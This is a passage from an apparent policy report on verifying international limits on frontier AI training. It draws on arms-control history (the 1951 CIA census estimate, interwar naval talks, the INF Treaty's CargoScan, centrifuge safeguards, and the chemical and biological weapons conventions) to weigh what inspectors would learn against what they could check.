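Nobody has measured either limit for AI, but Coe and Vaynman's account of what raises and lowers them gives a rough idea of both. The floor is higher for things that are small, quick to make, spread over many sites or hard to tell from permitted activities. In their example, a ban on producing the material for nuclear bombs needs inspections at a few large plants, which work slowly and are hard to disguise. A ban on turning that material into bombs could require inspections at many military bases, because the work is small-scale, quick and easy to pass off as ordinary explosives testing.

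AI agreements vary in a similar way. According to *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), data centers and chips are the only inputs to AI research that leave a notable physical footprint, and the research needs relatively few chips. A cap on the largest training runs is therefore more like the ban on producing bomb material, because inspectors can concentrate on a limited number of big sites. A ban on research into better algorithms is more like the ban on making bombs, because inspectors might have to look inside many ordinary offices and computing clusters, where they would see the know-how that the leader wants to protect.

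The floor also depends on how much a state would gain by cheating. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that a race to artificial superintelligence, meaning AI powerful enough to give its owner a decisive military advantage, is not a prisoner's dilemma. In its example, each country gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, the other gets nothing and the racer gets only 2, because racing risks war, loss of control over the AI, and a dangerous concentration of power at home. A country that expects its rival to hold back therefore does best to hold back too. If governments saw the race this way, they would have little reason to cheat, and light monitoring might be enough. But each would also have to believe that the other saw it this way. And a government that expected to control its AI safely might think winning was worth far more than 2.

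How much inspection a deal can bear depends on which other secrets inspectors would find nearby. Coe and Vaynman expect inspections to be safer in a country with a free press, at sites owned by civilian firms with no role in national security. They expect more danger where the government controls the press and the military owns the sites. By these standards, China may have more to fear from foreign inspectors than the United States does, even though it is behind in AI. But the comparison is very rough, because companies in both countries supply AI to the armed forces.

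How much inspection a deal can bear also depends on what counts as evidence of compliance. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* distinguishes vulnerabilities that states can hide by limiting what inspectors see from those that the evidence of compliance itself exposes. If an agreement requires a government to reveal where its bases are, a rival can use that list to choose targets, whatever instruments the inspectors use. An agreement on AI has the same problem if inspectors must know how a training run works, but if they only need to know its size, they may be able to check it without learning the training method.

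### Where AI falls among dual-use technologies

Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, apply the same trade-off to technologies with both military and civilian uses. They rate each technology on two scales. The first is how easily an outsider can tell its military uses from its civilian ones, which depends on what it looks like, how states develop and deploy it, and how quickly they can convert it from one use to the other. If the two are hard to tell apart, states need closer monitoring. The second is integration, or how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. Inspecting a highly integrated technology is more likely to reveal secrets unrelated to the agreement.

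Vaynman and Volpe rated 24 weapons technologies, some of them in more than one period, which gave them 29 cases.

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to distinguish** | Few obstacles to agreement; long-range rockets since 1970, early satellites (2 cases) | Inspections reveal too much, but states can restrict or avoid them; warships, aircraft (16 cases) |
| **Hard to distinguish** | States need close inspection but can often tolerate it; nuclear and chemical technology (6 cases) | The "dead zone"; cyber weapons, drones (5 cases) |

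In the dead zone, states need intrusive inspections but cannot safely allow them. Vaynman and Volpe found only one arms control agreement there, the Biological Weapons Convention, and it had major verification problems. They expect AI to fall in the dead zone too, because military AI will probably look like civilian AI from the outside, and any signs of its purpose will lie deep in its code. They also expect it to have so many uses that even a limited look at its algorithms could reveal secrets about other weapons and products.

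This may not settle the matter, for two reasons. Vaynman and Volpe left out technologies that only improve other weapons, such as microprocessors and communications, but they describe AI as a technology that enables many others, so their 29 cases may be a poor guide to it. More importantly, they ask whether inspectors can tell military AI from civilian AI, but an agreement need not depend on that distinction. A cap on training runs would apply to both a chatbot and a weapons system. Inspectors would have to tell a large training run from a small one, or from the everyday running of finished models, which is a different and possibly easier task.

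If inspectors can do that, a cap on the largest training runs is in the same category as limits on warships and aircraft, where Vaynman and Volpe found that states often reached agreements by relying on their own intelligence or by restricting where inspectors could go. A ban on AI research would probably stay in the dead zone. Technologies can also enter or leave the dead zone over time. Satellites entered it in the 1970s, when the same spacecraft could repair or sabotage another satellite. Rockets left it because the superpowers began to put their missiles in silos while civilian rockets still used open launch sites. Governments might be able to do something similar for AI by confining the largest training runs to dedicated sites with few other secrets.

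Vaynman and Volpe suggest limiting how states use technologies that remain in the dead zone, instead of what they build, so that each side can watch for the effects. But a state then discovers a violation only after the damage. Trump and Xi's Shenzhen agreement on human involvement in military decisions is a limit of this kind, but an outsider would find it very hard to tell whether a human had really taken part.

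### When rivals are unsure of each other

*Enemies in Agreement* (Vaynman 2026) examines how political volatility affects the design of arms control. It keeps the idea that monitoring exposes vulnerabilities and adds each state's uncertainty about how strongly its rival is tempted to cheat. A new leader, a cabinet reshuffle or public unrest in the rival state can increase that uncertainty, and Vaynman argues that this makes agreements more likely.

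The kind of agreement depends on what the two states believed before. States that used to expect cooperation become more cautious and sign a written agreement with light monitoring, such as exchanging reports. States that used to expect cheating would not have signed anything, but now see some chance that a deal could work and will sign if monitoring is intensive. If the United States and China are in the second group, political change could make them willing to sign an agreement on AI, but they would demand the kind of access that exposes the most know-how.

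## What government archives show about military inspections

Governments considered what foreign inspectors would learn long before states competed over AI. Their declassified papers show which secrets officials feared losing and which inspections they rejected. The papers cannot establish how much an inspection would have revealed, because most of the proposed inspections never took place.

### The CIA's estimate of 1951

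The most direct comparison of what two rivals would learn from inspections is the CIA's *Intelligence Implications of a Census and Verification of Armed Forces and Armaments*, a top-secret study of May 1951 known as SE-4. Diplomats in Paris had been preparing a meeting of the American, British, French and Soviet foreign ministers. Tufts and Lalor (1951) told colleagues in a memorandum that March that the Paris talks had shown the United States needed a firm position on inspecting each power's forces.

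The CIA considered whether the United States or the Soviet Union would gain more useful intelligence if each declared all its forces and weapons, from police units to atomic bombs, and let the other check the declaration. It assumed the two countries would do this in phases, as a first step toward limiting arms.

According to Coe and Vaynman, who quote from the body of the estimate, the estimate's analysts considered how much each side already knew about the other, how open the two societies were, and what new technology was coming. In effect, they were estimating how much additional information inspections would reveal, rather than simply assuming that the more advanced country had more to lose.

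The CIA thought that which side learned more would depend on the field. The Soviets already had far more information about the United States than the Americans had about the Soviet Union, so a well-designed census would probably teach the Americans more in its first phases. Whatever the census covered, inspectors would also notice the state of the economy, the quality of weapons, and how well soldiers were trained and maintained their equipment. The United States would gain more of this collateral information, because much more of it would be new to visitors to a closed country than to visitors to an open one.

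In atomic research, the CIA expected the reverse. Detailed inspection would let the Soviets "gain heavily" because their own intelligence on American work was limited. The CIA saw a similar danger growing in the later phases of the census, when both sides would have to disclose more sensitive information.

Equal access could favor either side, as two invented examples show. Suppose each country has 100 basic facts to disclose about its bases, troops and factories. If the Soviets already know 80 of the American facts and the Americans know only 20 of the Soviet ones, the Soviets learn 20 facts from full disclosure and the Americans learn 80. Now suppose the United States has 100 secrets in atomic research, the Soviet Union has 40, and each side knows 10 of the other's. If both open their laboratories, the Soviets learn 90 secrets and the Americans learn 30.

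The CIA therefore recommended keeping inspectors out of the laboratories. The census would exclude research and development, manufacturing processes and the details of new weapons, which the CIA called "the measure of US technological superiority". Inspectors would check numbers, types and sizes as freely as possible, but would not examine technical specifications or performance. Both countries would release the least sensitive information first and carry out each step at the same time. The CIA accepted that these limits would also reduce what the Americans learned about the Soviets.

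The CIA had little confidence in this plan. It was sure the Soviets would sign and carry out any such agreement in bad faith, and thought it would be extremely difficult to stop them from learning early what the United States meant to disclose late or never. The more the United States restricted inspectors to protect its own secrets, the more the Soviets could conceal, so the CIA called its two aims "largely contradictory". But it did not recommend refusing a census. It asked for a longer study of the difficulties. Two months later, the government approved a general policy on limiting and reducing armed forces, which the State Department's *First Progress Report on NSC 112* (1952) describes.

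The CIA reviewed SE-4 in 1954 and again compared what each side might gain in areas such as nuclear and conventional military research. It still saw a "grave danger" that the Soviets would turn a census to their advantage. But the sentence Coe and Vaynman quote from the review is almost identical to the one from 1951, so it may be evidence only that the CIA had not changed its mind.

The Soviet Union had strengths of its own. Later in 1951, Gleason, the acting secretary of the National Security Council, passed on another CIA estimate in *United States Programs for National Security*. According to this estimate, the Soviet Union had less atomic capability than the United States but had 175 line divisions. Inspections would therefore have revealed American strength in the atomic laboratories and Soviet strength in the number of divisions.

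The CIA could leave research out of its census because inspectors can count soldiers and bombers without examining research. A limit on AI training runs would be harder to fit to this plan because a large training run is research and development, the activity that the CIA wanted to keep closed to inspectors.

### British weakness and American caution between the wars

When the great powers held a series of conferences on limiting arms after the First World War, American officials expected to lose more than they gained from inspections because of what foreign inspectors would learn. They were particularly worried that the Japanese would find out too much about American defenses in the Philippines. Coe and Vaynman followed these arguments through British cabinet papers and histories of the talks.

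The United States was the leader, with a larger navy than Japan, but it refused inspection because it feared being attacked rather than copied. It was hiding how well it could defend one distant colony, and Japan could not have used that information to build better ships.

Britain objected to inspections because it was weaker than it looked. The Admiralty, which ran the navy, warned in 1932 that some stocks of war material had fallen to a dangerous level, and that this was acceptable only while other countries did not know. The minister in charge of the Admiralty referred to the "bareness of the cupboard". British ministers feared what France would conclude, as well as what an enemy would. Britain had promised in the Locarno Treaty of 1925 to help protect France from a German attack, and inspectors would have shown the French that Britain could do little to keep that promise.

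The Treaty of Versailles had limited Germany's forces, and Allied inspectors had supervised Germany closely enough to satisfy both the French and the British that it was complying. France insisted on inspections in any wider agreement on armies and air forces because it could not otherwise be sure that Germany would stay weaker. France was ahead of its main rival and saw inspection as a way to stay ahead, which is the opposite of what the realist objection predicts.

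The powers managed to limit only large warships, which they could monitor without inspectors. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, so spies and newspapers could follow its progress. The Admiralty considered inspection "clearly unnecessary" for counting ships or checking the size of their guns. A navy might get away with building a slightly overweight ship, but this would hardly matter.

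Armies and air forces were harder to monitor. A country with conscription could expand its army quickly, and factories that made commercial aircraft could switch to bombers. The powers would have needed inspectors to check limits on either, and British resistance to them wrecked the attempts at general disarmament. The naval treaties held back competition in large warships until the mid-1930s, while competition in other weapons continued.

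### Why the Soviet Union kept inspectors out

The Soviet Union was behind in nuclear weapons during the early Cold War, yet it refused almost every proposal for inspections on its territory until the late 1980s. If leaders had the most to fear from inspection, it should have welcomed inspection in those early years. In 1955 it rejected President Eisenhower's Open Skies plan, which would have let each side fly over the other's territory, calling it an excuse for spying. In 1957 it turned down a ban on nuclear tests and a halt to the production of bomb material, both with inspections.

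The United States and Britain argued with the Soviet Union for years about inspections for underground nuclear tests. Seismic instruments could not always distinguish a test from an earthquake, so the two Western countries wanted to send inspectors to the sites of suspicious tremors. The Soviets accepted that more evidence might be necessary, but wanted each country to decide for itself whether to let inspectors in. They later agreed to some inspections in principle, though fewer than the Americans wanted. The treaty that both sides signed in 1963 banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground.

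In a secret paper that year, American analysts concluded that the Soviets mainly feared revealing targets. An inspector who travels to a remote site learns what is there, and the United States could have used this knowledge to plan a strike on Soviet nuclear forces. A country with few missiles has more reason to worry about this, because its enemy might hope to destroy them all at once. The analysts also thought that Soviet leaders fundamentally objected to admitting an authority they did not control.

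The analysts were guessing about a rival, and few internal Soviet records from the period are available to check their guesses. But the Soviets said something similar publicly in a 1959 disarmament proposal to the United Nations. They described a contradiction between the need to admit inspectors and the fear that others would use what inspectors learned before disarmament was complete. They proposed to increase inspection in stages as the two sides disarmed.

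The Soviets did support some inspections. In 1959 they accepted them in Antarctica, far from any important Soviet base. At one point in the talks on freezing nuclear forces, they even proposed inspecting declared missiles and the factories that made them, presumably to catch American cheating.

Because the Soviets usually refused inspections, American public proposals also make the United States look more willing to accept inspectors than it was. Officials in Washington expected Moscow's refusal to keep inspectors out of both countries, so they did not need to think much about what Soviet inspectors would learn in the United States. Coe and Vaynman report that Washington sometimes proposed inspections it would have considered unsafe at home, confident that the Soviets would refuse and give it the moral high ground.

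### The 1964 freeze and SALT I

In 1964 American negotiators publicly asked for inspections that American officials privately doubted the United States could accept. The negotiators proposed to freeze both sides' intercontinental and medium-range missiles, bombers and missile defenses at existing levels, and to verify the freeze with extensive inspections in both countries. The United States was clearly ahead. *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–4–63* (1963), a report by American intelligence agencies, had found no evidence that the Soviets were trying even to match the number of American weapons for intercontinental attack.

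The Soviets refused the inspections. They also had good reason to dislike the freeze, which would have left them with fewer weapons than the Americans, so their refusal alone doesn't show that they objected to inspection.

The American doubts are better evidence for the realist objection. Officials noted that inspectors checking re-entry vehicles, the parts of a missile that carry its warheads back through the atmosphere, might learn sensitive details of American warheads. They might also learn about penetration aids, the devices that help warheads get past missile defenses. The officials decided that opening the factories was not in the American interest, but that they could not judge Soviet compliance without a closer look. In terms of Coe and Vaynman's model, the least access that would reassure the United States was more than it could safely give. The secrets were technical, and the Soviets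 could have copied them or learned how to defeat the technology.

The United States and the Soviet Union reached a similar agreement in 1972, in the first round of the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I), by doing without inspectors. Coe and Vaynman attribute the change to spy satellites, which could reliably count missile launchers but not missiles. The negotiators therefore limited silos and submarines. Each side could still build missiles without launchers, but neither had to open its factories to inspectors.

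Satellites may explain less of the change than this suggests. By 1972 the Soviet Union had built many more missiles, so a limit no longer meant accepting a large American lead. The Soviet Union might still have refused the freeze in 1964 even if the same satellites had been available.

### The inspections "anytime, anywhere"

Satellites were much less useful for monitoring the missiles that the two countries tried to ban in the 1980s. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty negotiations covered land-based missiles such as the Soviet SS-20, which could hit targets across Europe, and the American Pershing II, which could hit Moscow very quickly. These missiles were smaller than those in silos, and their mobile launchers could move at night and hide.

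In the first round of talks, from 1980 to 1983, the United States proposed "anytime, anywhere" inspections, with almost unlimited access to any site connected with missiles. The Soviets refused because they believed the Americans would use the inspections to learn the strengths and weaknesses of Soviet weapons.

As an agreement became more likely, American officials began to consider that Soviet inspectors with the same rights might learn about stealth technology, advanced radar and how American companies made weapons. Critics called the inspection plan the "Fruit Loops" proposal, because the Soviets could have demanded to inspect Kellogg's cereal factory. The CIA recommended giving up on-site inspections altogether. William Burns, director of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, told Congress in 1988 that inspections of this kind would have put American security at unnecessary risk.

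Work on a narrower method had begun in late 1983, after the first round of talks broke off. The Pentagon asked Sandia National Laboratory, which works on nuclear weapons, for ways to monitor the exits of a missile factory. In 1986, Sandia began working on specific designs and built a full-scale site to test the equipment. American negotiators also began to focus on more limited inspections that year. They later proposed permanent monitoring at just one factory in each country.

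The Soviet factory made two missiles that looked much alike, the SS-20, which the treaty would ban, and the SS-25, which it would allow to stay in production. Inspectors who examined every missile leaving the factory would have caught any SS-20, but they would also have learned a great deal about the SS-25. The Soviets would not accept revealing that much, and the Americans would not have accepted it at a factory of their own.

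The banned SS-20 missile and the permitted SS-25 had identical first stages, but their second stages had different dimensions. The Americans therefore designed an X-ray sensor for the factory exit that could measure the second stage while the missile stayed inside its canister. That single measurement was enough to distinguish the two missiles and revealed very little else, so inspectors could check for SS-20s without learning the technical details of the SS-25.

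The Americans understood that the Soviets could still hide some violations, and they accepted that risk. The treaty also allowed inspectors to check the initial declarations, watch the destruction of missiles, confirm that sites had closed, and visit listed sites at short notice. The two sides argued about how much information the sensor, called CargoScan, revealed, even though its use was so limited. After the treaty took effect, the Soviets complained that it was recording images several centimeters larger than the agreed size.

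The Soviet position had changed even more than the American one. In August 1986, the Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee, debated inspections of forces in Europe. The arms negotiator Oleg Grinevski argued for them because Soviet inspectors would learn important things about the Americans. Sergei Akhromeev, the head of the General Staff, replied that foreign inspectors would see weak, disorganized Soviet divisions and "all that shame". The politicians outvoted him. Eduard Shevardnadze, then foreign minister, later wrote that the opposition to inspections was mostly an effort to hide Soviet inadequacies.

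Several Soviet agencies also came to think that they had exaggerated the danger of inspections. They decided this before American inspectors had monitored any Soviet missile factory, so their new view, like their earlier fear, was a judgment about likely leaks. Still, their change of mind is a good reason not to treat an official's fear as a measurement of the danger. The CIA's fears about atomic research in 1951 may have been just as exaggerated.

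By 1987 the Soviets were proposing to let inspectors inside missile factories, while the Americans wanted them to stop at the gates. Some of the Soviet offers were probably bluffs. Less than a month before the two sides completed the treaty, they were still arguing about verification, and the Americans were trying to keep some of their sites off the list. The United States had first demanded access to everything, but in practice it was now more reluctant than the Soviet Union to host inspectors.

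### Do leaders object more than followers?

Coe and Vaynman also examined Iraq, the clearest case of a weak state refusing inspectors for a reason other than hiding a forbidden weapon. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors searched the country for nuclear, biological and chemical programs, and Iraq often obstructed them at the palaces and security offices of its ruler, Saddam Hussein. Iraq had suspended the programs by 1996, but the United States was trying to overthrow Saddam. On captured recordings, his officials discuss whether the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime.

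Iraq had reason to worry. The CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with people planning a coup. So a rival did exploit inspections, though to reach conspirators rather than to copy technology. Many American officials took Iraq's obstruction as a sign that it still had weapons to hide, and the United States invaded in 2003.

| Case | Who objected | Ahead or behind | Secret it feared for | Outcome |
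|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interwar talks | United States | Ahead of Japan at sea | Defenses in the Philippines | Limits on large warships, without inspections |
| Interwar talks | Britain | Weaker than it looked | Low stocks of war material | No limits on armies or air forces |
| Census plan, 1951 | CIA, in private | Ahead in atomic weapons, behind in ground forces | Atomic research, manufacturing, new weapons | No census |
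| Open Skies, test ban and freeze, 1955–64 | Soviet Union | Behind in nuclear weapons | Mainly the location of targets | No overflights or freeze; underground tests still allowed |
| Freeze, 1964 | United States, in private | Ahead | Warheads and penetration aids | No freeze |
| INF talks, 1980–87 | Soviet Union, at first | Behind in much military technology | Missile details, disorganized forces | Treaty with narrower inspections |
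| INF talks, 1980–87 | United States, later | Ahead in much military technology | Stealth, radar, industrial processes | Treaty with narrower inspections |
| Iraq, 1991–2003 | Iraq | Far behind the United States | Saddam's security | No deal, then war |

These cases do not show that leaders generally object more than followers. Both leaders and followers objected, and the most persistent refusals came from the Soviet Union and Iraq, which were behind. American objections were usually private and may be undercounted, because officials who expected a Soviet refusal had little need to write down their own objections. Coe and Vaynman also chose these cases to test a theory about the dangers of inspection, so the table does not measure how often states object across all arms talks.

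The United States and weaker states differed more clearly in the secrets they wanted to protect than in the number of objections they raised. During the Cold War, American officials worried mostly about technology that the Soviets could copy or defeat, as the realist objection would predict. Weaker states worried more about revealing targets, empty stores and disorganized troops, and about threats to the regime. There were exceptions, since the Soviets also wanted to protect their missile designs and the Americans had once worried about the Philippines. But the pattern fits the suspicion that Washington and Beijing would fear losing different things.

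If so, a method that hides American training recipes, as the sensor hid the details of the SS-25, might satisfy Washington but not Beijing. Chinese officials could object even to an inspector who read no code, because a walk through the data center might expose a weakness.

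## What happened when inspection reached advanced civilian industry

The archives mostly concern military sites, but companies hold most of the know-how in AI and must protect it from competitors as well as enemy governments. Foreign inspectors already enter advanced commercial plants that enrich uranium or make chemicals. A plan to send them to biological laboratories and drug factories collapsed in 2001, when the United States rejected it.

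### Uranium plants

A gas centrifuge is a fast-spinning cylinder that separates uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a nuclear chain reaction, from the slightly heavier uranium-238. One machine separates very little, so a plant links many of them in groups called cascades. Most power reactors need uranium with a few percent of uranium-235, while bombs need around 90%, and the same machines can make both. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons, therefore wanted its inspectors to see the halls that house the cascades. The plants' owners wanted to keep inspectors out because the design of the machines was valuable to competitors and to any country that wanted a bomb.

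The uranium enrichment plant at Almelo in the Netherlands turned the inspectors away. In *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, a set of interviews from PNNL, an American national laboratory, a former IAEA official recalls that inspectors could work outside the halls, but that they could not then give any assurance that the plant was not enriching uranium beyond the level it declared. Such disagreements held up a common approach for more than a decade, according to *The Hexapartite Safeguards Project* (Walker, 2017).

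The project in Walker's title began in November 1980. It brought together the IAEA, its European counterpart Euratom, and six countries with centrifuge technology: Britain, West Germany, the Netherlands, the United States, Japan and Australia. Even the three European countries, which enriched uranium together, struggled to agree. By late 1981, Walker writes, Britain and West Germany feared that the Dutch would make their own deal with the inspectors over the plant at Almelo.

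Gordon, Stewart and colleagues (1981), in *Selection of Potential IAEA Inspection Strategies Involving Cascade Access*, considered 290 combinations of instruments, places and procedures for a plant planned at Portsmouth, Ohio. They judged 84 practicable and reduced these to ten candidate strategies. Under the most open arrangements, inspectors would install and service their own radiation monitors in the halls. Under more closed ones, plant staff would replace sealed parts while the inspectors read the signals from elsewhere on the site. Staff might also carry a sealed instrument through the hall while the inspector waited outside. Gordon and colleagues thought this would be the hardest to make work, because the inspector would need proof of where the instrument had been.

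Inspectors can check a uranium enrichment plant without learning what the spinning part of a centrifuge is made of or how it stays balanced at high speed. They can measure enrichment from the gas in the pipes. Uranium-235 gives off gamma rays of a known energy, so a detector held against a pipe can measure how much of it is inside. Comparing that with the total uranium in the pipe gives the enrichment. To rule out bomb material, inspectors only need to know whether the figure is far above what a reactor uses. They can also compare the pipework with the layout the plant declared, and look for places where someone could feed in or draw off uranium unseen.

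In February 1983 the project chose what it called limited-frequency unannounced access. Inspectors would do much of their work outside the cascade halls and enter the halls a limited number of times, without warning. Menzel (1984), in *Safeguards Approach for Gas Centrifuge Type Enrichment Plants*, presents this as the best solution for commercial plants, reached after two and a half years of study.

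A few surprise inspections can be as effective as many scheduled ones. Suppose, for illustration, that inspectors arrive on twelve random days a year. If a plant needs 60 days to make bomb material, the chance that at least one visit falls in that period is about 88%. If it needs only 10 days, the chance drops to 28%, and inspectors must visit more often or rely on instruments left in place. Similarly, occasional visits would be much more likely to catch a forbidden AI training run that lasts three months than one that lasts a week.

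The project also wanted the rule to apply equally to all technology holders, according to *Gamma techniques for IAEA (International Atomic Energy Agency) safeguards at centrifuge enrichment*. Britain and the United States, which already had nuclear weapons and did not have to accept IAEA inspections, also committed to the rule. So countries with advanced technology accepted equal inspection once inspectors could check the product without examining the design. But these countries were mostly allies, and each had its own centrifuges. They worried mainly that know-how would spread to outsiders, whereas an American government in an AI agreement would worry about the other party.

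The best-known theft of centrifuge designs was by A. Q. Khan, an engineer at a Dutch subcontractor. In the mid-1970s he took designs home to Pakistan, which later used them in its nuclear weapons program. The theft did not involve inspectors, so keeping the IAEA out of Almelo would not have prevented it.

The serious weakness of inspecting only known plants was that governments could hide others, not that inspectors saw too little of the machines. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, finds that the IAEA's earlier system repeatedly missed nuclear facilities that governments had not declared, and that Iraq nearly developed nuclear weapons despite inspections. Governments responded by letting inspectors look in more places. A wider search need not reveal more about the design of centrifuges, because an inspector can check whether a suspicious warehouse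 contains them without learning how they work.

### Chemical plants

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1993, bans chemicals made as weapons, but nearly all the ingredients also have peaceful uses. One solvent in ballpoint ink can be turned into mustard agent in a single step. So inspectors would have to enter ordinary commercial plants to check the ban. The United States had roughly 20,000 of these plants, with about a third of the world's capacity, according to the Office of Technology Assessment's *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (1993), a study for Congress.

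The study contains a commercial version of the realist objection. American companies led the world in many chemical processes, so they probably had the most to lose. Producers in many other countries used older methods that competitors already knew, so there was less to steal from them. A leading company's advantage could be something quite small, such as a better catalyst, a slight change in temperature or the order in which chemicals enter a reactor.

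The first big dispute about access within the US government, however, was over government secrets. In March 1984, according to an intelligence memorandum that Coe and Vaynman quote, the Office of the Secretary of Defense wanted "unimpeded" access to all military or government-owned facilities. The intelligence agencies, the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the State Department objected. They did not want Moscow to gain access to American bases and intelligence sites unrelated to chemical weapons merely by making a complaint, and they opposed proposing terms that the United States could not itself accept.

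President Reagan sided with the Defense Department. The White House's secret 1984 directive, *US Initiative to Ban Chemical Weapons*, called for "anywhere-anytime" inspections of military sites and other sites that a government owned or controlled. It also directed officials to look for ways to protect sensitive sites unrelated to chemical weapons, so Reagan chose this access before anyone had worked out how to protect them. The access would also have been unequal, because the wording covered practically every factory in the Soviet Union, where the state owned them, but left out most private companies in the United States.

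The final convention also covers private plants, and it protects sensitive sites through managed access. The host can cover equipment, turn off computers, remove documents and choose the inspectors' route, but if it closes off an area, it must satisfy them some other way that nothing forbidden is there. American negotiators often spoke about companies' secrets, but the Office of Technology Assessment considered protecting national security secrets a much greater problem in the negotiations.

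The chemical industry had secrets to protect, but it was surprisingly willing to accept inspectors. In 1991 the American trade association and its foreign counterparts asked negotiators to extend inspections from plants that handled listed chemicals, which were mostly in Western countries, to any plant capable of making weapons. This would have spread the burden more evenly and made it harder for other countries to hide a weapons program in an ordinary factory. The US government liked the idea until it realized the new rule would open some highly sensitive military facilities to routine inspection. It then helped narrow the definition of a capable plant, as did some developing countries that wanted to protect their young industries.

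### How much a chemical inspection revealed

A trial inspection at a Monsanto plant in Luling, Louisiana, gives the most direct evidence of what a determined inspector could learn. The team included a Monsanto chemical engineer who did not know the plant and was assigned to act as a spy. He looked around, read the plant's records, and learned enough about the production process to save a competitor significant time and money.

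This supports the realists' fear that an expert can learn a lot from an ordinary visit. But the engineer had no inspection duties, so he could concentrate on spying for two and a half days, and his hosts watched him less closely than the rest of the team. The Office of Technology Assessment thought the result might be a worst case. The trial did not test how much he could have learned with the control panels covered and the records locked away, which would be more informative.

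The convention has several rules to reduce what inspectors learn:

- Routine inspections are short and infrequent. A commercial plant handling the more dangerous listed chemicals gets 48 hours' notice and a visit of up to 96 hours, at most twice a year. Plants making more common chemicals get five days' notice and a visit of no more than 24 hours.
- The host can ask inspectors to analyze samples on site and to test only whether chemicals covered by the treaty are present. A full analysis of residue from a valve might reveal what else the company makes.
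- A government can reject individual inspectors before they ever visit. Inspectors have to sign secrecy agreements that last for five years after they leave the job.
- The inspecting organization can ask only for the minimum information it needs, and must restrict company secrets to staff who have to see them.

The rules are stronger than the punishments for breaking them. The head of the organization can waive an inspector's immunity from prosecution for a serious breach, but the Office of Technology Assessment pointed out that this matters only if the inspector is in a country willing to prosecute. It also saw an unavoidable problem in hiring, because the people best able to inspect a chemical plant are those who have worked in the industry, and they are also best able to steal its secrets. An inspector whose government runs the industry at home may feel pressure to pass on what they saw.

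American politicians wanted still more protection. Supporters of the convention postponed a Senate vote in 1996 because they were not sure they could win it, according to the Congressional Research Service (2002). When the Senate approved the convention the following year, it required the president to certify that no sample taken in the United States would go to a foreign laboratory. This protected chemical recipes but somewhat weakened verification, because inspectors who disagreed with their hosts about a trace of some chemical could not have it tested at an independent laboratory abroad. If other countries demanded the same exemption, the United States would be less able to check on them.

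No case of an inspector passing on a company's secrets appears to have become public since inspections began in 1997. This is encouraging but not conclusive, because companies often discover a theft only when a competitor starts selling a similar product at a lower price. By then it would be hard to tell whether an inspector, an employee or a hacker took the secret, and the company might not want to disclose the loss.

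Before the inspections began, the Office of Technology Assessment expected them to increase industrial espionage only marginally, because spies had easier methods. In a 1992 survey, eight of the 11 chemical companies that responded reported attempts to steal their secrets. Current or former employees were involved in 37% of the chemical industry's incidents, and foreign companies or governments in 35%. Companies that had suffered thefts were probably more likely to respond, so these figures may exaggerate how common theft was. Still, a foreign government that can bribe an employee has little reason to wait for one of its nationals to join the right inspection team. Inspections may therefore add little to the secrets already leaking, even when an inspector could learn as much as the Monsanto engineer did.

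### Why the United States rejected biological inspections

The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention bans biological weapons but has no verification measures. Whitehair and Brugger recount in *BWC Protocol Talks in Geneva Collapse Following U.S. Rejection* that in 1995 its members began negotiating a protocol to add them. By 2001 the chairman had a 218-page compromise text, which would have required countries to declare certain facilities and let inspectors visit them. On July 25 the American negotiator rejected it and said no changes could make it acceptable.

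In *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol*, Mahley (2001) made an argument that matches the realist objection almost exactly. He said the United States had the most extensive biodefense program that any participant had described, and so had the most national security interests at risk. If the rules required countries to declare enough to reveal all their biodefense work, the danger to US secrets would be "truly unbearable", but narrower rules would let other countries hide weapons research at undeclared sites.

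Mahley also worried about companies' commercial secrets. A plant's total capacity can reveal the size of a market, and the arrangement of ordinary equipment can reveal how a company keeps its costs down. He argued that a company could not be sure what inspectors would infer, even if it used all the protections in the protocol. Using those protections might also make an innocent company look as if it had something to hide. Another delegation had asked negotiators to remove the references to commercial secrets because they were "the concern of only a few advanced countries". This must have worsened American fears about the motives behind the protocol.

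The American drug industry's trade association was open to some inspections, but it wanted due process and a presumption of innocence. It feared the loss of business secrets, damage to companies' reputations and expensive new regulations. The industry had unusually good reason to protect its research. The Office of Technology Assessment estimated that new drugs reaching the market in the 1980s had taken an average of 12 years and about $194 million each to develop.

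Even so, trade secrets alone probably would not have defeated the protocol. American chemical companies had secrets too, yet the United States had joined the Chemical Weapons Convention four years earlier. Mahley explained the difference by saying that inspections would find much less in biology. Chemical weapons ingredients come from a limited number of plants with recognizable equipment, but almost any sizable biological facility could make weapons. He estimated that the United States had thousands or even tens of thousands of relevant sites. Officials had concluded that even the most intrusive inspections physically possible would not give useful, accurate or complete information.

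If that was right, the United States had good reason to refuse even a small leak, because it would get almost nothing in return. In Coe and Vaynman's model, the problem would be that no safe amount of access could catch enough violations. Mahley's claim is stronger, since he thought that no amount of access would catch enough.

The United States also had an objection unrelated to what inspectors might see. Some countries wanted members of the protocol to give up export controls on biological technology, and Washington refused. *Proposed Biological Weapons Protocol Unfixable, U.S. Official Says* (Kellerhals, 2001), a State Department news report, lists biodefense, business secrets and export controls together. In such statements, officials give every reason that might persuade an audience, so the list does not show which one was decisive. Biodefense is the most likely candidate. Coe and Vaynman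 quote a history of the Soviet biological weapons program which concludes that in the 1990s Washington gave up the chance to inspect Russian sites mainly to protect its own biodefense work.

Most other countries in the talks disagreed with the United States. Speakers for more than 50 of the roughly 55 countries had supported the chairman's text as the basis for a decision, according to Pearson, Dando and Sims, in *Compounding the Error in Rejecting the Composite Protocol*. Some Americans also disagreed with their government. At the July hearing where Mahley (2001), in *The Biological Weapons Convention*, testified for the State Department, former ambassador James Leonard argued that the protocol was clearly imperfect but would make the United States safer. Several of the supporting countries had advanced drug industries, so a technological lead in biology was not enough by itself to make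 governments refuse inspection.

### How AI companies differ

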